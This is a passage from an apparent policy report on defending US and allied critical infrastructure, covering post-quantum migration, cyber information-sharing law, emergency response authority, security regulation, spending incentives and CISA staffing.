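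Buyers can write these requirements into contracts. To guide purchases, CISA published a list in January of product types that use post-quantum standards, according to Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. But R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) reports that by September only 16 post-quantum implementations had the certification that federal buyers look for. The institute, a free-market think tank, sees no sign that certification is speeding up. The government is therefore pressing agencies to buy products that its own testing process is delaying.

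Operators also need to test each change on a copy of the system, since the new keys and signatures are larger and older equipment may reject them. After the change, they have to switch off the old methods, because an attacker may otherwise be able to make two machines fall back to a weaker one. The NSA accepts that some equipment cannot switch to the new methods and tells owners to isolate it, monitor it and plan its replacement.

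### Web traffic and industrial equipment

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, reported on 1 December that 73% of the human traffic reaching its network already had post-quantum encryption. Adoption spread this far because a handful of companies make the browsers, which update themselves, and Cloudflare runs the servers at the other end of the connection and could upgrade them once for all its customers. After that, the share of protected traffic depended mainly on how many visitors had a recent browser.

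The 73% figure covers encryption and does not mean that the certificates use post-quantum signatures. It also excludes the separate connection between Cloudflare and a customer's own server, as well as automated traffic, including whatever pumps and substations send to their control rooms.

No comparable figure for industrial equipment appears to be public. The closest example may be American air traffic control, where the Federal Aviation Administration has asked industry to help it move to new encryption. ExecutiveGov lists old infrastructure, compatibility and limited supplier offerings among the difficulties.

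The size of the new signatures is one reason to expect trouble. An ML-DSA signature at the level the NSA requires is 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type. Some remote equipment still uses links of 9,600 bits per second, over which the new signature takes nearly four seconds to send instead of about a twentieth of a second. A controller may also lack the memory to check the new signatures, and utilities keep controllers for decades.

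However, many industrial controllers exchange commands without encryption. A town whose pumps accept instructions from anyone on the network gains nothing from a quantum-resistant link elsewhere. The attacks of summer 2026 showed that it should first take its controllers off the internet. It should then ask for quantum-resistant firmware checks whenever it buys new controllers. Large utilities with valuable secrets and long-distance links have more reason to start replacing their encryption now.

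An earlier federal estimate put the cost of migrating government systems, excluding national security systems, at $7.1 billion. It assumed a 2035 deadline. Finishing important systems by 2030 or 2031 brings much of the spending forward and may raise the total, because agencies will have to replace some equipment before it wears out. There appears to be no reliable public estimate for private infrastructure. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing keys and certificates, told CyberScoop that operators short of money and staff would find the change hardest. He has an interest in urging everyone to hurry, but little reason to exaggerate that problem.

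### Acting on evidence that firms may not see

The agencies had a good reason for secrecy, because criminals could use a published method of attack long before operators had replaced the encryption it breaks. But the usual 90 days of secrecy for software flaws is too short for a repair that takes years. The secret also becomes harder to keep as more companies learn it and as other AI models rediscover it.

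Mark Dalton of R Street argues that firms should take the same steps whatever the secret evidence shows. He is right about the inventory, which every firm will need anyway. In the summer, months before the disclosures, AFCEA reported the view that "we don't need any more information before we start acting".

The evidence matters more for deciding how fast to replace encryption. Suppose a power company could finish in 2028 instead of 2031 by spending an extra $2 million, and a successful attack on its encryption in those three years would cost $50 million. The extra spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such an attack by more than four percentage points. The company cannot tell from descriptions such as "significant" and "not immediate and widespread" whether the reduction would be that large. Dalton also warns that firms might read "immediate" as an instruction to finish at once,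 and cause outages by putting new algorithms on equipment that cannot handle them.

Firms also have some reason to be wary of the NSA's advice on encryption. In 2014 NIST withdrew its support for a method of generating random numbers after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. A hidden weakness is less likely in the new standards, because they came out of an open competition in which cryptographers from many countries attacked one another's designs. The companies' endorsement is some reassurance too, although AI developers who made discoveries of this kind and cloud providers who will sell the upgrades are not neutral.

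The government could inform firms without publishing the attack by letting independent cryptographers with security clearances study the discoveries and state publicly how urgent the danger is and which kinds of system should move first. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, the panel that assessed Anthropic's papers, did something similar for public research. Its members agreed that the published attack was far from practical and that migration should continue, which gave managers more guidance than the agencies' statements did. Even naming the affected systems would give attackers a hint, so the cleared cryptographers might have to keep their advice general at first.

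The AI companies could also publish a digital fingerprint of each discovery, as Anthropic does for software flaws, and the agencies could set a date to review whether the details still need to be secret. Once the details were released, outsiders could check whether the evidence existed in December 2026 and whether it justified the warning. A power company setting its 2027 budget would still have to trust the government's warning, and would have more reason to if the government offered to pay part of the cost of replacing its encryption faster.

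## Sharing information and dividing authority

In December 2026 the government knew about a danger to encryption that companies could not see, but companies learn of most attacks first because the intruder is on their networks. If a town reports a locked water controller within the hour, officials can warn the next town in time for it to unplug its own. Tatyana Bolton of the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, made a similar argument after the July attacks on water systems, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

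### Why companies keep quiet

When a company reports a break-in, customers can cite the report in a lawsuit, regulators can open an investigation, competitors can mention it to buyers, and investors may sell their shares. The company's contracts may also forbid it from sharing a customer's data. Its lawyers will often prefer to wait until the facts are clear, but by then the warning is much less useful.

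Some secrecy is sensible. Anthropic did not publish most of the flaws its Mythos model found, which CSIS's Faulhaber cites as an example of withheld information. But publishing them would have helped attackers as well as defenders, and Anthropic was privately reporting flaws to the people who could fix them.

Even a company that fears none of this has little reason to share, because its warnings mostly help others. Suppose two power companies, East and West, each see attacks the other has not. Receiving the other's warnings is worth $3 million to each company, and sending warnings costs each $1 million in staff time and legal risk.

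| | East shares | East keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| West shares | Each gains $2 million | West loses $1 million, East gains $3 million |
| West keeps quiet | West gains $3 million, East loses $1 million | Neither gains anything |

Whatever East does, West is $1 million better off keeping quiet. The same is true for East, so neither shares and both miss a gain of $2 million.

Suppose a law protects two companies from lawsuits and cuts each one's cost of sharing information to $200,000. Each would gain $2.8 million if both shared. But each would still be $200,000 better off receiving the other's information without sharing its own, so the law doesn't give either company a reason to share.

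Reciprocity gives West a reason to share. If it receives warnings only while it sends its own, it gains $2 million by sharing and nothing by keeping quiet. Without a formal rule, the companies can get the same result by dealing with each other repeatedly. If each stops sharing for good once the other holds back, West can gain $3 million once by keeping quiet or $2 million every time by sharing. Sharing is more profitable if the chance of another exchange is always above one in three. Legal protection lowers that threshold to one in 15, so the two remedies work best together.

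Companies need legal protection when sharing information costs them more than the other side's warnings are worth. If those warnings are worth $3 million to each company but a lawsuit could raise the cost of sharing to $4 million, each would lose $1 million even if both shared, so a promise to share in return would not persuade either of them.

Reciprocity also has limits. East may not know that West has detected anything, and West can meet a formal rule by sending trivial reports. A strict rule would also exclude a small water utility that has nothing to contribute, even though its weakness may endanger others. It makes more sense to require contributions from large companies and send small ones the warnings whether or not they contribute.

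### The 2015 law and its lapses

The main American protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shares its initials with the agency CISA. It covers technical facts about a threat, such as the internet address an attacker used, and measures for blocking it. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) summarises the protections. People generally cannot sue a company for sharing this information or for monitoring its own systems. Competitors can exchange it without breaking antitrust law and, unlike firms making an agreement under the Defense Production Act, do not need the attorney general's advance approval. The information stays out of public records and keeps its status as a trade secret, and federal agencies mostly cannot use it for purposes other than cybersecurity.

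Under the 2015 law, customers can still sue a company over the break-in itself, for example if it left a controller online with a default password. Its reputation can also suffer if the news gets out. Sharing is voluntary, but a company that shares must first remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

The law expired on 30 September 2025, during a dispute over federal funding. Congress revived it on 12 November, let it lapse again at the end of January 2026, and renewed it on 3 February. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) notes that this renewal was retroactive, so companies that had shared information during the gaps were protected, though they could not have counted on that at the time. The stopgap funding law of September 2026 extended it to 11 December, when most of the Defense Production Act is also due to expire.

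Thirty-five business associations want Congress to keep a clause in the House defence bill that would extend the cyber information-sharing law through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech.

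Industry groups told Congress that Gold Eagle depends on the law's protections. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by lawyers at Wiley, suggests that if the law lapses, contracts or government policies might replace those protections. It also advises companies to check whether the law covers everything they do with Gold Eagle. A contract could require the government to keep a report confidential, but it could not prevent lawsuits by customers who had not signed it.

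The evidence that lapses reduce sharing is weak. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reports that the autumn 2025 lapse seems to have had limited effect. One reason may be that a separate 2002 law with no expiry date protects some of what infrastructure owners voluntarily tell the government, though not what they tell one another. Companies may also have expected Congress to renew the lapsed law.

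Sharing can also collapse while the law is in force. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing programme sends technical warnings between computers free of charge. In 2024 the Homeland Security Department's inspector general found that the number of warnings shared through it had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one big contributor stopped supplying them. Wiley Rein credits the law with helping companies and the FBI respond to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telecoms networks, but nobody can compare that response with one made without the law. A long renewal is still worthwhile, because it costs little and spares companies from rewriting their legal advice every few months.

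### Where companies and officials meet

Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) are private membership bodies, mostly organised by sector. One of them, WaterISAC, briefed its members during the summer attacks. An ISAC can protect a victim's reputation by passing on a warning without naming the victim, but members rely on the 2015 law for protection against lawsuits. The electricity centre belongs to the organisation that enforces the industry's reliability standards, so it has to keep members' information from the enforcement staff. Federal funding cuts have led some centres to charge for membership, including the centre for states and towns after CISA stopped funding it in September 2025. The towns that most need membership may be the least able to afford it.

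CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) brings technology companies, operators and agencies together to plan defences and work on particular incidents. It gives members access to one another's experts but does not itself give them legal protection. It was still operating in May 2026, when CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, proposed a new working group of agencies and operators to write "joint action plans", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense*.

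Companies discussed policy with the government through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council until the Homeland Security Department abolished it in March 2025. The council was exempt from the law that opens federal advisory meetings to the public, so an electricity company could describe a weakness without revealing it to attackers. Its successor, ANCHOR-CI, followed 16 months later. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as a set of councils that will advise the department for an initial two years. EIN Presswire's *CISA announces new advisory body to improve federal efforts in cybersecurity* lists councils for single sectors, several sectors, industry and regions. Keeping meetings private does not protect anyone from lawsuits. A body that may close after two years also gives companies less reason to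 build the ongoing relationships that make sharing worthwhile.

Large companies also share information through their own channels. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure connects utilities such as Duke Energy and NextEra with companies in other sectors, and T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response* lists shared vulnerabilities and dependencies between sectors among the alliance's priorities. A bank could use the alliance to learn which substation its data centre relies on, but a town water office lacks this channel because it is not a member.

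Congress decided in 2022 that voluntary reporting was not enough and told CISA to write a rule requiring many infrastructure companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The rule was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*. In the two-company example, a duty to report penalises a company for staying silent. The duty works less well if companies spend the first three days of an attack filling in forms for several agencies, which is one reason industry objected to the draft rule.

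### Who leads in an emergency

CISA's draft plan for a national cyber emergency, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), was open for public comment until February 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. Until there is one, the 2016 plan remains in effect, according to CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. In November 2026, Matthews described in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* how the draft would apply to an attack that threatens lives or the stability of government.

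The draft divides the work into four parts. CISA leads technical help for victims, the Justice Department and FBI lead the pursuit of attackers, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, and the victim leads its own recovery. Each sector also has a lead agency that knows the industry, such as the Energy Department for electricity.

| Body | Main role | Power to direct a power company's response |
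|---|---|---|
| CISA | Technical help, and coordination between sectors | None |
| FBI | Investigating and disrupting attackers | Can obtain evidence with a court's approval |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Collecting agencies' intelligence and seeking its declassification | None |
| Energy Department | Knowledge of the electricity industry | Emergency orders under the Federal Power Act |
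| NSA | Foreign intelligence, and protection of national security systems | None |
| Treasury | Banks and payments; also leads Gold Eagle | None |
| National Cyber Director | Coordinating policy in the White House | None |

Officials rate incidents on a six-step scale from 0 (white) to 5 (black), and the plan applies from level 2. At level 3, they call an incident "significant" and may form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, in which the agencies agree on priorities. The draft names no chair who can overrule the other agencies. Disputes go up to the Cyber Response Group, a committee led from the White House.

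### An attack on a regional grid

Suppose intruders open circuit breakers at a power company at 6 p.m. one day in January, and 400,000 homes in three states lose electricity. Staff drive to the substations to close the breakers by hand. Existing electricity rules give the company about an hour to tell CISA, the Energy Department and the electricity ISAC. It also calls the FBI.

By 9 p.m. the FBI wants the company to leave an infected server untouched so that investigators can copy its memory. CISA and the company want to wipe it and restore the controls. The draft directs the agencies to coordinate but does not specify whether preserving evidence or restoring electricity takes priority. Because the company owns the server, it can normally decide, but it may hesitate to refuse an agency whose help it needs.

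At midnight a second company finds the same intruder but still has power. The Energy Department wants the company to cut its control links to its neighbours. CISA prefers to keep them open for a few hours to see where the intruder goes. Neither agency can command the other. The energy secretary can order the company to cut the links only after the president declares a grid security emergency. The draft's list of relevant laws, which CISA calls incomplete, omits section 215A, which gives the secretary this authority. It is therefore unclear how the order would fit with the coordination group's decisions.

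The members of the Cyber Response Group also have to reach consensus on how severe the attack is, and the National Security Council steps in if they cannot. Two agencies in the Cyber Response Group can agree to form the coordination group without waiting for the others. The coordination group also forms automatically after a significant incident if the power company is on the confidential list of operators whose failure could be catastrophic.

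By morning, hospitals are running short of diesel. Emergency managers handle physical effects like this through a separate coordination group. They want to reconnect the substation that feeds the largest hospital, but the cyber group suspects that the intruder still controls it. The draft does not specify which group should decide. It lists tasks that agencies still had to complete, including common procedures for cyber and physical emergencies, detailed instructions for running the cyber group, and a process for scoring severity.

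On the second day, local banks cannot process payments, so the Treasury joins the response. The NSA finds evidence abroad that a foreign state is responsible, and the intelligence director's office tries to declassify enough of it to help the power companies. Investigators discover that the intruder used an unknown flaw in a remote-access product. Wiley's lawyers stress that a report to Gold Eagle does not replace an incident report, so the first company may have to describe the same attack to five bodies.

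If the money runs out, the homeland security secretary can declare a significant incident after consulting the National Cyber Director. This opens a special fund for up to 120 days, which can be renewed. The draft calls for a study by the Cyber Safety Review Board afterwards, but the administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain also divides authority, but companies get technical advice mainly from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC also issues warnings and manages the response to nationally significant attacks. Departments remain responsible for their own sectors, and the Cabinet Office coordinates them, according to its evidence to Parliament from around 2023, *Cyber resilience of the UK's Critical National Infrastructure (CNI)*. The NCSC does not regulate companies, so they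 can ask it for help without going to a body that might fine them.

In spring 2026 the government introduced a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge. GovCon Exec's *UK Security Minister Calls for Industry Cooperation in Building AI-Powered Cyber Defense* lists three promises: treat cybersecurity as a board matter, join the NCSC's Early Warning service, and require suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic protections. A minister wrote to nearly 200 companies asking them to sign.

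The pledge mostly avoids the problem that East and West face, because Early Warning gives companies information without requiring them to report their own break-ins. That makes the pledge easy to sign, but the government will learn little from it. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced, would create a separate duty to report serious incidents, with a first notice due within 24 hours. The pledge's promise about suppliers may achieve more, since it reaches smaller firms that a minister would not write to.

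The European Union shares specialists as well as information. Its Cybersecurity Reserve, created by a law that took effect in February 2025, consists of private response companies that the EU has vetted and hired in advance. A national authority can request their help with a serious attack, such as one on hospitals, and should get an answer within 48 hours. Each country stays in charge of its own response. If the companies' contracted time isn't needed for responding to attacks, it can go towards preparing for them.

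The Reserve has €36 million for three years, or about €440,000 a year for each of the 27 member states. At an assumed €2,000 a day, that pays for about 220 days of one specialist's time per state each year. Pooling the money, like pooling spare transformers, helps when countries suffer attacks at different times, but a coordinated attack on several countries would soon exhaust the fund. In the imagined blackout, an answer after 48 hours would help with rebuilding the network but come too late for the first decisions.

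### What the Five Eyes agencies agreed

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States told business leaders that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) asked them to disconnect systems that did not need to be online, patch faster, deal with unsupported equipment, limit who can log in, and rehearse for a break-in. The agencies acknowledged that "these actions are not new" but called them newly urgent.

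The statement sets no deadlines and creates no new channel for sharing. It is mainly useful because it gives a company working in all five countries the same advice in each, and because a security manager can show it to a reluctant board. It advises companies to patch faster, but Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, told Newsweek that companies sometimes test hurried updates too little and cause outages. A power company should therefore put more effort into testing updates faster as well as installing them faster.

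Four of the countries needed one signature each, because their national cyber centres are part of their signals intelligence agencies, while the United States needed two, from the NSA and CISA. A single agency can intercept an enemy's plans and warn a power company without going through another one. But the American division has some value, because companies may tell a civilian agency things that they would keep from a spy agency.

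### One lead or several

A single lead official would help most when agencies disagree and a decision is needed within hours. If five agencies must all agree, and each has an independent 90% chance of answering within an hour, the chance of a decision in that hour is 59%. If one equally responsive official could decide alone, the chance would be 90%. Companies would also know which official to call.

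Faulhaber, who wants a stronger lead agency, also proposes a permanent place where CISA, the Energy Department, the FBI, the armed forces and state officials can work together. A shared room would be valuable if an attack took down phones and email, but the president or Congress would still need to give someone the power to settle disagreements.

The best argument for sector leads is their specialist knowledge. Engineers at the Energy Department are more likely than a cyber coordinator to know that opening a certain breaker will black out the next state. Someone who does not know this could make a quick decision that causes a larger outage than the break-in would have. Staff at sector agencies also know the operators personally, which matters when cooperation is voluntary.

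A central lead is also a single point of failure. CISA has had no permanent director since January 2025 and has lost many of its staff. If every decision had to go through CISA, a second emergency could overwhelm it. With separate sector agencies, if one fails, the others can keep working.

In its October strategy, CISA claims the leading role in national cyber defence while promising to help sector agencies and states "act locally". ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* reports that CISA also plans to find and remove attackers already inside critical infrastructure. CISA generally needs the owner's permission to do that outside federal networks, and a strategy cannot give it more authority.

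One named official, with a deputy ready to take over, could settle disputes between federal agencies within a fixed time, including over which sector gets scarce engineers first. The Energy Department would still decide what to order a power company to do, and the company's own staff would still decide how to do it safely. CISA could use the next Cyber Storm, a large national exercise it runs every two years, to test whether that official can settle a dispute over a power company's control links within an hour.

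## What makes operators do the work: rules, money, staff and measurement

Even an official who can settle a dispute between agencies within an hour depends on the security work operators did in the years before the attack. Governments have tried to get that work done by ordering it, paying for it and lending staff to do it.

### Pipelines: a rule that changed

Until 2021, American pipeline companies followed the TSA's cybersecurity guidelines voluntarily. Three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, the TSA ordered critical operators to name a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents within 12 hours and compare their defences with the guidelines. According to GAO at the time, a second directive in July 2021 required ransomware protections, a contingency plan and a yearly review of each company's network design.

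Operators objected that the second directive suited office computers better than pipelines. A fixed deadline for patches or new passwords made little sense for a controller that they could restart only during a shutdown. In July 2022 the TSA rewrote the directive to specify outcomes. Operators had to separate their office and pipeline networks so that one could keep running if the other failed, control who could log in, watch for intruders and patch according to risk. Each company wrote its own plan for meeting these requirements, and the TSA approved the plan and inspected the company against it.

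Sherman (2024), in *Surface Transportation*, testified for GAO that the TSA had also extended the reporting deadline from 12 hours to 24. But TSA (2023) added a requirement that operators test at least two objectives of their response plans in exercises every year.

The Homeland Security Department's inspector general reported in 2023 that the TSA had trouble checking compliance and that several critical operators had missed at least one requirement of the second directive. According to HSToday, the TSA could not easily identify which requirements remained unresolved, because it had no formal system for tracking them. The audit covered the 2021 versions, so it is weak evidence about the rewritten directive. But Sherman noted that by November 2024 the TSA and the department had fully carried out only one of six GAO recommendations on transport cybersecurity. One of the unfinished recommendations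 was to develop ways to measure whether efforts to protect internet-connected devices worked. There appears to be no public evidence on whether pipelines are now harder to break into.

### The grid standards and the water rule

Congress set up a permanent system for the high-voltage grid in 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts standards with the industry, and federal regulators approve them or send them back. Violations can carry penalties of more than $1 million a day. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations.

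Early versions of the cybersecurity standards let companies decide which of their assets were critical. In 2009 NERC's security chief, Michael Assante, complained that only 31% of the companies answering a survey had identified at least one critical asset. Companies took on duties for every asset they identified, so they had a reason to identify few. Later versions used fixed criteria, such as a power plant's output. The standards still leave out most local distribution lines, the part of the grid that hackers switched off in Ukraine in 2015.

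The Environmental Protection Agency tried to regulate the cybersecurity of water systems without a new law. In March 2023 it sent states a memorandum telling them to check cybersecurity during sanitary surveys, the inspections states carry out every few years. EPA reasoned that existing rules covered a system's equipment and operation, which now included its computers. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water associations joined them. They argued that EPA had created a new duty without public consultation or authority from Congress. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and EPA withdrew it in October.

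Six weeks later, hackers took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The attack was one of several on water systems whose controllers were exposed to the internet and often still had a default password. A survey would look for that kind of weakness, but surveys are years apart, so it might well have come too late.

| | TSA pipeline directives | Grid standards | EPA memorandum |
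|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Explicit power to issue urgent directives | A law on reliability that names cybersecurity | A new reading of old inspection rules |
| Who had to act | Critical pipeline operators | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | States, and through them thousands of water systems |
| Industry's part | Objected, then advised on revisions | Helps to write the standards | Joined the lawsuit |
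| Outcome | In force since 2021, with yearly renewals | In force since 2008 | Suspended after four months, then withdrawn |

The pipeline and grid rules had clear legal authority and applied mostly to companies that had engineers and could pass on costs. One pipeline directive cites a law on inspecting the 100 most critical pipeline operators, a number that one agency can manage. EPA had to rely on state inspectors, many of whom knew little about computer networks, and some states did not want the job. The cases differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. The court also never ruled on whether EPA's reading of the law was correct.

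That reading would be riskier today. In 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law, and a task force report from Auburn University concluded that Congress would have to write cybersecurity laws more precisely.

But clear authority does not guarantee compliance. A 2018 law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks. No court has blocked it, but EPA said in 2024 that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 had violated its basic requirements.

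More rules can also divert effort. The Auburn task force warned that companies facing overlapping requirements may concentrate on compliance instead of their worst risks. Clinton, who prefers incentives, similarly objects to putting one shared problem under five regulatory regimes, though he accepts that market forces alone will not produce enough security.

### How much a firm should spend

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland worked out how much a firm should spend on security if it counts only its own losses. Let v be the chance of a breach without extra spending and L the loss from one, so the expected loss is vL. Spending an amount z lowers the chance to S(z). The firm chooses the z that maximises:

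(v − S(z)) × L − z

The firm keeps spending until another dollar would avoid less than a dollar of expected loss. In one of the two families of curves studied, the probability of a loss after spending z is S(z) = v × e^(−az), where v is the probability with no spending and a measures how effective the spending is. If the loss would be L, the best amount to spend is z = ln(avL) ÷ a. As a share of the expected loss with no spending, vL, this is ln(x) ÷ x, where x = avL. The share peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when x is about 2.7. If x is below 1, the firm should spend nothing, because even the first dollar avoids less than a dollar of expected loss. If x is very large, spending a small share of the expected loss removes nearly all the risk.

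The 37% of expected loss is a ceiling, and many firms should spend less. Later researchers proved that the ceiling holds for a wider class of curves, but also found curves for which it fails. Suppose a firm can avoid an expected loss of $1 million only by building a separate network for $900,000, and half a network is useless. The firm should then spend 90% of its expected loss. Some hardening is similarly all-or-nothing, so 37% is a rule of thumb at best.

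Even a firm that follows the model perfectly leaves most public losses uncovered. Suppose a water utility has a 20% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $5 million, and every $255,000 of yearly spending halves the remaining chance. Its expected loss is $1 million a year. Under the model, it should spend about $370,000 a year, which lowers the chance of a successful attack to 7.4%.

If an attack would also cost the town $45 million, the town still faces an expected loss of about $3.3 million a year. The right amount to spend, counting everyone's losses, is about $1.2 million, which lowers the chance of such an attack to 0.7%. The utility would recover only about $330,000 of the extra $850,000 through its own avoided losses, so somebody would have to contribute at least $520,000 a year or order the utility to spend the money.

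### Grants, tariffs, tax breaks and insurance

Grants can reach operators with no money of their own. The 2021 infrastructure law provided $1 billion over four years for state and local cybersecurity, and states had to pass at least 80% of their share to local governments. But applying for a grant takes staff time, and a grant that ends after a few years is better suited to buying a firewall than to employing someone to maintain it. Grants may also pay for work that a large company would have done anyway.

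Electricity companies can often recover the cost of security work from their customers. Regulators usually let a utility pass on operating expenses, such as wages, without adding a profit. If it buys equipment, customers repay the cost over several years, plus a return on the unpaid balance. If they repay $100,000 a year for ten years with a 10% return, a $1 million purchase costs them about $1.55 million. That gives the utility a reason to invest, but also to buy equipment when training would help more. In 2023 federal regulators began letting utilities earn a return on some cybersecurity expenses for up to five years.

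Scott Orton, whose company sells equipment for separating networks, argues in SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* that the Treasury could motivate operators by classing cyber defence as capital spending. That incentive depends largely on the regulators who set electricity rates, not on the Treasury. Capital treatment can be a disadvantage for income tax, because a company normally deducts an operating expense at once but spreads the deduction for equipment over several years. A tax credit would be simpler, but it would not help a town water office that pays no income tax.

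Insurers can charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them, and many have required safer log-ins. But an ordinary policy covers only the firm's own losses and claims against it, so the premium does not reflect most of the harm an attack does to the public, such as a town losing its water supply. Insurers also fear attacks that hit thousands of customers at once. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks, which are among those that worry governments most.

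Direct grants and shared engineers therefore look more useful than the alternatives for small public utilities. Rate recovery suits large electricity companies if regulators check what customers get for the money.

### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August, more than 100 companies called for collective action on cyber defence and warned that only months were left to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks governments to fund cyber defence, "starting with essential services that lack the staff or budget to act". It also asks the leading AI companies, several of which signed it, to provide "significant funding" and hands-on support.

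*Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats*, in Hürriyet Daily News, pointed out that the letter does not suggest how much anyone should pay. The signatories also made no new financial commitments in it, though some had already given money or computing time separately. Anthropic, for example, had a fund of credits for defenders. Because the letter sets no amounts, each signatory could free ride on the others. A joint fund could reduce that risk if each company's pledge took effect only once the total reached a set figure.

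Wolfgang Goerlich of IANS, a security advisory firm, noted that none of the 116 signatories was a hospital or water utility. His colleague Summer Craze Fowler said in IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) that access to advanced models would not help operators whose staff did not know how to use them. She proposed subsidised defences and a corps of trained defenders.

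### CISA's staff

CISA would be the obvious place to base such a corps, but it is short of staff. It had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 in December, the latest total in MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. More left during a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security in early 2026. Nick Andersen, the acting director, told Congress that six highly technical specialists had resigned in one day and that most of CISA's preventive services were on hold or much reduced (MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*).

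By 25 November CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more, with the usual hiring limits waived. But MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that the agency was nearly 1,000 people below its January 2025 level, according to figures cited in Congress six days earlier. That implies a workforce of about 2,300, which another 400 hires would raise to about 2,700 if nobody else left.

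Hiring takes time even when money is available. About 250 prospective CISA employees were waiting for security clearance in September, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*. While CISA is recruiting, the administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut around 900 posts and $700 million from the agency, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns about the agency's ability*. The White House says the cuts would eliminate duplicate programmes and return CISA to its core work, after what it calls censorship of lawful speech. The proposed cuts may make a CISA job look insecure to an engineer who could work for a private company instead.

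The effect on operators is harder to establish. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) cites an industry source who said companies were less sure whom to share intelligence with. That is one anonymous opinion, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA's leadership wrote in November 2025 of a 40% vacancy rate in key areas. GAO could provide better evidence if it does the study that House Democrats requested in August, in which it would ask operators what had changed.

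### Reserves and volunteers

A reserve gives the state access to specialists it could not afford to employ full-time. Estonia's Cyber Defence League grew out of the informal network of experts who helped keep banks and government websites running during a wave of cyberattacks in 2007. In 2011 the government made it part of the Estonian Defence League, a volunteer military organisation. Its members work for companies and public bodies, and include lawyers as well as engineers. Once they have passed security checks, they train and take part in exercises in their own time.

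A civilian authority can call on the Cyber Defence League in an emergency. The members have already passed checks and practised together, so the authority doesn't have to recruit strangers during an attack. In peacetime, the volunteers also take what they learn back to their employers.

There appears to be no public record of the League restoring a major operator after a destructive attack, so the evidence that it works comes mainly from exercises and its long survival. Estonia also has about 1.4 million people, and many of its specialists know one another. In a national attack, volunteers' own employers will need them. If 60 of 100 reservists work for banks, utilities or security companies dealing with the same attack, the reserve may have only 40 available.

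Representative Zach Nunn introduced the FORCE Act in May 2025 to create an American reserve. As Nunn (2025) describes it in *Mobilizing America's Best*, volunteers with skills in cybersecurity, logistics and emergency response would join units at agencies such as Homeland Security, Defense and Commerce, and the president could activate them in national emergencies. Presidents have rarely used the similar executive reserve that already exists under the Defense Production Act. The bill does not appear to have passed.

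Michigan's experience suggests that a reserve may go unused if the conditions for activating it are too strict. The state set up a volunteer cyber corps in 2013 but at first could deploy it only if the governor declared an emergency. No governor did so for a cyberattack, and in 2017 the legislature let the corps help local governments that asked. A locked water controller in one town would rarely justify a national emergency either. The FORCE Act would help small operators more if a state could request volunteers for an ordinary incident, or to spend a weekend taking controllers off the internet.

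Volunteers also need legal protection in case a repair goes wrong, and rules that bar them from selling their employer's products to the town they are helping. They can't replace permanent staff, because someone has to maintain the pumps after the volunteers leave.

### Measuring results

Officials can easily count flaws reported, operators contacted or models made available, but these figures measure only activity. A water customer benefits only if attackers have less time to exploit a weakness or if service returns sooner after an attack. EPA's count of some 700 vulnerabilities it helped water systems remove is closer to measuring that benefit than a count of reports would be, but it does not show how long each vulnerability had been open.

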